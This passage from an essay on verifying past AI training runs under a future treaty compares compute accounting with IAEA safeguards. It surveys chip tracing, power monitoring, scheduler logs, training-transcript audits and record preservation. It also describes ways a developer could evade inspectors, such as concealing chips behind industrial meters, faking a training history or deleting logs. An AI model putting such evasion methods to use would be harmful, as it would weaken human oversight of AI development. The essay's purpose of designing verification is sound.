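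Baker and colleagues suggest counting hours of chip time to avoid some of these problems. The inspectors assume that the owner ran each declared job efficiently, work out how many chip-hours it should have needed, and ask what the chips were doing for the rest of the time. This prevents an owner from hiding a run behind better utilisation than the inspectors expected, but it can make an honest owner look guilty. At 30% utilisation, a run of 10^26 operations takes 93 million chip-hours. If the inspectors assume 50%, they will accept only 56 million, leaving 37 million unexplained, which would be enough for a secret run of nearly 7 × 10^25 operations.

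The owner would reply that the software had been inefficient. This may well be true, but an owner who was cheating would say the same, and inspectors would have as much trouble checking the claim as the IAEA had checking the Y plant's losses.

### Traces of a past run

Chip purchases are a good place to start because the sellers have their own records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If one owner had all of these chips, and they matched the chips in the illustration, that owner could complete more than a hundred runs of 10^26 operations in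 a year.

The missing chips almost certainly have many owners, but some are missing because people diverted them deliberately. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. They also want owners to count a broken chip as working until somebody certifies its destruction. Most chips that owners have already scrapped have no such certificate, so inspectors would have to take the owners' word for when those chips stopped working.

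Knowing who owns the chips is also not enough, because a developer that owns none could have trained a large model on chips rented in somebody else's data centre. Inspectors would need the data centre owner's invoices as well as the developer's declaration, and any disagreement between the two would be useful evidence.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) considers an AI version of the itemised inventory that nuclear plants send to the IAEA. It would list the chips, memory and networking equipment at each data centre. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no authority exists to demand it. More generally, Krawec advises copying the IAEA's practice of comparing a state's declarations with inspectors' measurements and information from other sources. That seems right for past training, where any single source is likely to have gaps.

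Electricity records may be the best evidence outside a developer's control. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) calculates that a run of 10^27 operations over 740 days would need about 19,800 chips and draw about 30 megawatts. The obvious way to hide the chips would be to put them behind the meter of a larger industrial site. Even 2,000 chips would draw 3.3 megawatts, and the paper estimates that fewer than a thousand sites use enough power for this to be under a fifth of their consumption. A site with its own generator could divert power to the chips, but the change would show up in its electricity exports, monthly generation reports or production figures. Many of these records would still exist years later, and inspectors could get them from a utility or a statistics office.

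Electricity bills are much less useful at a declared data centre. If the owner trained a secret model when the chips should have been serving customers, the bill would hardly change. More frequent power measurements can sometimes reveal the difference, because chips that train a model together work in step, so their power use rises and falls together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a meter outside the chips can detect training hidden among declared work of another kind. The best evasion it found still escaped detection about one time in seven after a day, but needed 93% more compute to get the same result. But the meter has to be running during the training, and a monthly bill cannot replace it.

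Satellite images can help date a large data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten write that analysts can reliably recognise one from its cooling equipment if it uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s. One automatic classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all those below it. In the illustration, a year-long run of 10^26 operations needs fewer than 8,000 chips, so it could have taken place in a building the classifier would miss.

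The most useful records inside the data centre are probably the logs of the scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs. They list when each job started and ended and which chips it used. Inspectors could compare them with electricity use, network traffic, files written to storage and customers' bills, as the IAEA compared the Y plant's logs with one another. If 8,000 chips were supposedly idle for a year but the cooling system ran at full power, the owner would have to explain why.

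A training run also produces checkpoints, copies of the weights that developers save along the way so they can restart after a failure. Checkpoints and training data are much more revealing than a log, but they are large and sensitive. An undeclared checkpoint would be very strong evidence of an undeclared run, but failing to find one would prove little, since a developer may have deleted checkpoints and data for ordinary reasons.

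Employees' memories are harder to erase than records. According to Baker and colleagues, large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees. The people who might know about a hidden run include the researchers who worked on it, the managers who approved it, the staff who ran the data centre and the accountants who paid for the equipment. Some may notice only that a declaration does not fit what they remember, for example because it lists their team as using chips that it never had. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors routinely interview many employees in private, for the same length of time, so that nobody can tell who reported something. They admit that this might fail if the developer split the work up carefully and chose loyal people.

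### Repeating parts of a training run

Shavit proposed in 2023 that developers keep a training transcript for each model. The transcript contains the training data in the order it was used, the settings of the run, including the seed for its random numbers, and a series of checkpoints. In principle, inspectors could repeat the whole run from this and check whether they got the same weights. But this would take as much computation as the original training, and small hardware effects would make the results diverge anyway.

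Inspectors can instead repeat a few short stretches. They load one checkpoint, train it on the data listed next in the transcript, and compare the result with the following checkpoint. If the two are close enough, that stretch is probably genuine. When a fraction c of the stretches is false and inspectors repeat n of them at random, the probability of picking at least one false stretch is about

1 − (1 − c)^n

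If 5% of the stretches in a training transcript are false, inspectors who repeat 45 stretches chosen at random have a 90% chance of including at least one false one. If the transcript has 1,000 equal stretches, repeating 45 of them takes 4.5% of the original compute. For a run of 10^26 operations, that is 4.5 × 10^24 operations, so the audit could need an exemption from the compute limit in MIRI's draft.

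*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a test that takes less computation. For a short time after training on some data, a model predicts that data better than other data of the same kind. For each stretch of training, inspectors can take a sample of the listed data and check whether the model's predictions improved more on it than on data the developer had held back. If the developer had not trained on the listed data, the improvement should be no greater.

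The same test gives a rough upper limit on how much of the listed data the developer skipped. Suppose inspectors set a mark that 10% of the held-back examples fall below. If only 2% of the listed examples fall below it, the developer can have skipped at most about a fifth of the listed examples. Choi and colleagues tried this on small language models, with up to a billion weights in the cases they plotted. Their methods caught every attack then known from earlier research and added as little as 1.3% to the compute of the original run. They cautioned that the methods were not provably robust, and that a test using so little compute would almost certainly miss changes to a few data points.

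A more serious weakness for past training is that a developer with enough time and computing power might be able to construct a false history that ends in the real weights. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues propose making the developer fix the random seed and the order of the data before training starts, but it is too late to impose that condition on a run that finished in 2024.

A transcript also cannot show that there were no other runs. Shavit notes that companies that volunteer their transcripts might have trained other models without disclosing them. In IAEA terms, a transcript helps show that an entry in a declaration is correct. It helps show that the declaration is complete only by giving inspectors a figure for declared training that they can trust when they calculate the compute balance.

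### Methods that need preparation

Researchers have improved on the transcript since 2023, but mostly for future training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional demands to repeat part of the run. Liu and Sharma tested the method on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, and it can also be used to check whether a particular item was in the training data. *OVIG* (2026) describes a similar check for a customer who pays a provider to train a model. The customer publishes the procedure beforehand, and the provider commits to the evidence after training. This is of little use for an old run whose procedure nobody outside the company saw.

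Other proposals would record what the chips do. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that each data centre keep a registry of its chips' activities, which inspectors would check partly by rerunning some of the work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that taps the network traffic of a group of chips and keeps a record for later analysis. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that secure hardware issue a receipt for every job. If the receipts account for the data centre's full capacity and none belongs to a forbidden run, the owner has shown that no such run took place there.

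The receipts come closest to what inspectors would want, because they would allow inspectors to measure the unexplained remainder. But they would cover only chips that had the hardware, and only from the day it was installed. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, neither on-chip metering nor cryptographic proof of training was good enough in April 2026 to enforce a treaty.

Under Shavit's scheme, each chip would save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory at random times, about once every ten days. By examining 60 chips a year from a fleet of 100,000, inspectors could then catch a training run of about 10^26 operations within a month, with 90% probability. Without those fingerprints, they could examine all 100,000 chips and find nothing, because an ordinary chip keeps no history of the models it has trained.

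### What the law makes developers keep

The rules on keeping AI records are patchier than the five-year rule in South Africa's safeguards agreement. The European Union's AI Act, which takes effect in stages, sets detailed record-keeping duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) explains that the provider of such a system must keep its technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market. The provider has to keep the system's automatic logs for only six months, unless the system's purpose or another law calls for longer, and neither rule requires anyone to keep the weights.

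Those logs record how a system behaves in use. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) argues that they will guarantee investigators a minimum of evidence after an accident. That is a sensible purpose, but the logs would not help much to establish how many chips trained the model three years earlier.

Separate articles of the Act cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their developers must document the compute used in training, which is the figure an inspector would need for declared runs. Article 111 gives developers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. Some developers will therefore have to document training they carried out before they had any duty to keep records of it.

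The larger gap is in models that never reach the market. The Act's documentation rules apply to models that a developer offers in the EU, so they would not cover one that a company trained and kept for its own research. The Act also exempts purely military systems. A dishonest declaration would be most likely to omit these models.

### Where computation differs from uranium

The compute balance has more in common with the IAEA's estimate of what the Y plant could have produced than with the U-235 balance. Separative work and operation counts both measure effort, which leaves nothing behind to weigh. The IAEA could check its estimate against the U-235 balance, but inspectors of past training would have no comparable second calculation. If 6 × 10^25 operations are missing from a compute balance, they may have been used to train a secret model or may never have been performed.

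This also limits what inspectors can achieve with more effort. They could have measured the tails at Pelindaba again, but they can't measure past chip utilisation. Once the chips are doing other work, the only evidence of how busy they were earlier is any records made at the time.

Laboratories could also date the Y plant's logbooks from their ink and paper fibres, but a computer file has neither, and its owner can usually change the date attached to it. To establish that a training log is old, inspectors would need a copy that somebody else has held since the log was supposedly written, such as an outside backup or a file attached to an old invoice.

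A trained model is also far easier to hide than a bomb's core. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up about two terabytes, and Baker and colleagues quote a price of $90 for a drive of that size. South Africa could put its melted-down cores under IAEA seal and show that it no longer had them for weapons, but a company that deletes a model's weights in front of inspectors shows only that it has deleted one copy. Shavit notes that people can copy weights without detection and run a trained model on consumer hardware, so even a perfect inventory of data-centre chips would not reveal where an old model had gone.

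If inspectors did find a set of weights, they would have trouble judging it, whereas they could measure an ingot's enrichment with a detector. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that other experts can confirm, but that no comparable method exists for detecting the harm an AI system might do. Inspectors could test the model's capabilities, but Scher and Thiergart describe the science of such tests as still early.

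The size of training run worth looking for also changes over time, whereas a South African bomb needed as much HEU in 1989 as in 1979. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a run of 4 × 10^24 operations in 2026 could match one of 10^26 in 2023, and inspectors would need about 27 times the accuracy to find it in a fleet of the same size. But a hidden model, unlike HEU, loses much of its value as newer models overtake it.

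Some differences from the South African case help inspectors. The IAEA relied mostly on the AEC's own records, whereas an AI developer leaves records with other companies. It usually buys its chips from one and its electricity from another, and may rent its building from a third, often in different countries. Baker and colleagues also point out that compute is much easier to account for than algorithms and training data, the other main ingredients of AI, which take up almost no space. A state that makes its own chips and runs its own power stations would be much harder to inspect, and is also the kind of party other governments would most want to check.

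If a company has many outside suppliers, inspectors might be able to check a large training run about as well as the IAEA checked the Y plant's capacity. They could probably rule out a hidden programme that used a large share of the company's chips for a year, but they could not rule out a single run that used a few percent of the chips and that the company had recorded as failed experiments.

### Keeping records before there is a treaty

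The strongest reason to make developers preserve their records now is that inspectors cannot recreate them later. A developer today could lawfully destroy most of what an inspector would want to see, as South Africa could with its weapons papers, and might do so just to free up storage.

An article in War on the Rocks proposes national laws requiring AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to produce tamper-evident records. A secretariat run jointly by the participating countries would receive narrowly defined reports on how chips are used. The article concedes that a country with a large lead in AI might see little benefit in joining.

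Cost is a weak objection to keeping checkpoints. As a rough illustration, a checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights might take up 16 terabytes, including the extra numbers needed to resume training. A hundred checkpoints would fill 1,600 terabytes, or about $72,000 worth of drives at the price Baker and colleagues quote. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation costs nearly $140 million. Proper storage with backups would cost several times as much as the bare drives, but still well under 1% of the cost of training.

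The security objection is much stronger, because every stored checkpoint could be stolen, and one from the last days of training may be nearly as good as the finished model. A law that forced each developer to keep a hundred checkpoints for ten years could do more to spread dangerous models than to control them. The training data may include medical records or, in a government project, classified intelligence. It may also include material that the developer had no right to use, and the archive would then be evidence for a lawsuit.

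Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the risk, such as encrypting the data, leaving it with its original owner, keeping only a random sample, or storing some of it for only a few days. Brief storage would work for inspectors who check a data centre continuously, but inspectors who arrived three years later would find that data deleted.

Developers could reduce the conflict by depositing cryptographic hashes of their files with an outside body. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the string. The hash reveals nothing useful about the file's contents, but once it is deposited, the developer can no longer alter the file undetected. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what developers could sign and tie to a model in this way, including the versions of its data and code, the type of chip, and the start and end times of the run.

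When a treaty came into force, inspectors could ask for the files themselves and check them in what Shavit calls a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides have examined and that has no outside connection. The cluster would do some of the checking that cleared inspectors did in South Africa, since it would process the secret files and show inspectors only the results.

A hash proves only that a file existed on the day of the deposit. If a developer deposits its 2024 logs in 2027, it has had three years to edit them. Regular deposits from now on would be much more convincing, because a developer that wanted to hide a run would have to falsify its logs during training, before it knew which other records inspectors would compare them with. A law that announced the duty to deposit logs a year in advance would give developers time to delete records, so it would have to forbid deletion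 from the day of the announcement.

Someone would also have to preserve the records. *Document-Based Nuclear Archaeology* (2022) describes an attempt to preserve the operating records of JEEP II, a small Norwegian research reactor that ran for more than fifty years. The researchers had to handle both paper and digital records and document where each came from so that later users could trust them. AI developers change their software far more often than a reactor operator does, so a scheduler log from 2023 may be unreadable in 2033 unless they also keep the program that wrote it.

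If governments could agree on only a small set of records, the best choice would be chip inventories, scheduler logs and electricity readings. These contain the evidence about undeclared runs and reveal much less than weights or training data. The checkpoints could stay with the developer, who would have good reason to guard them.
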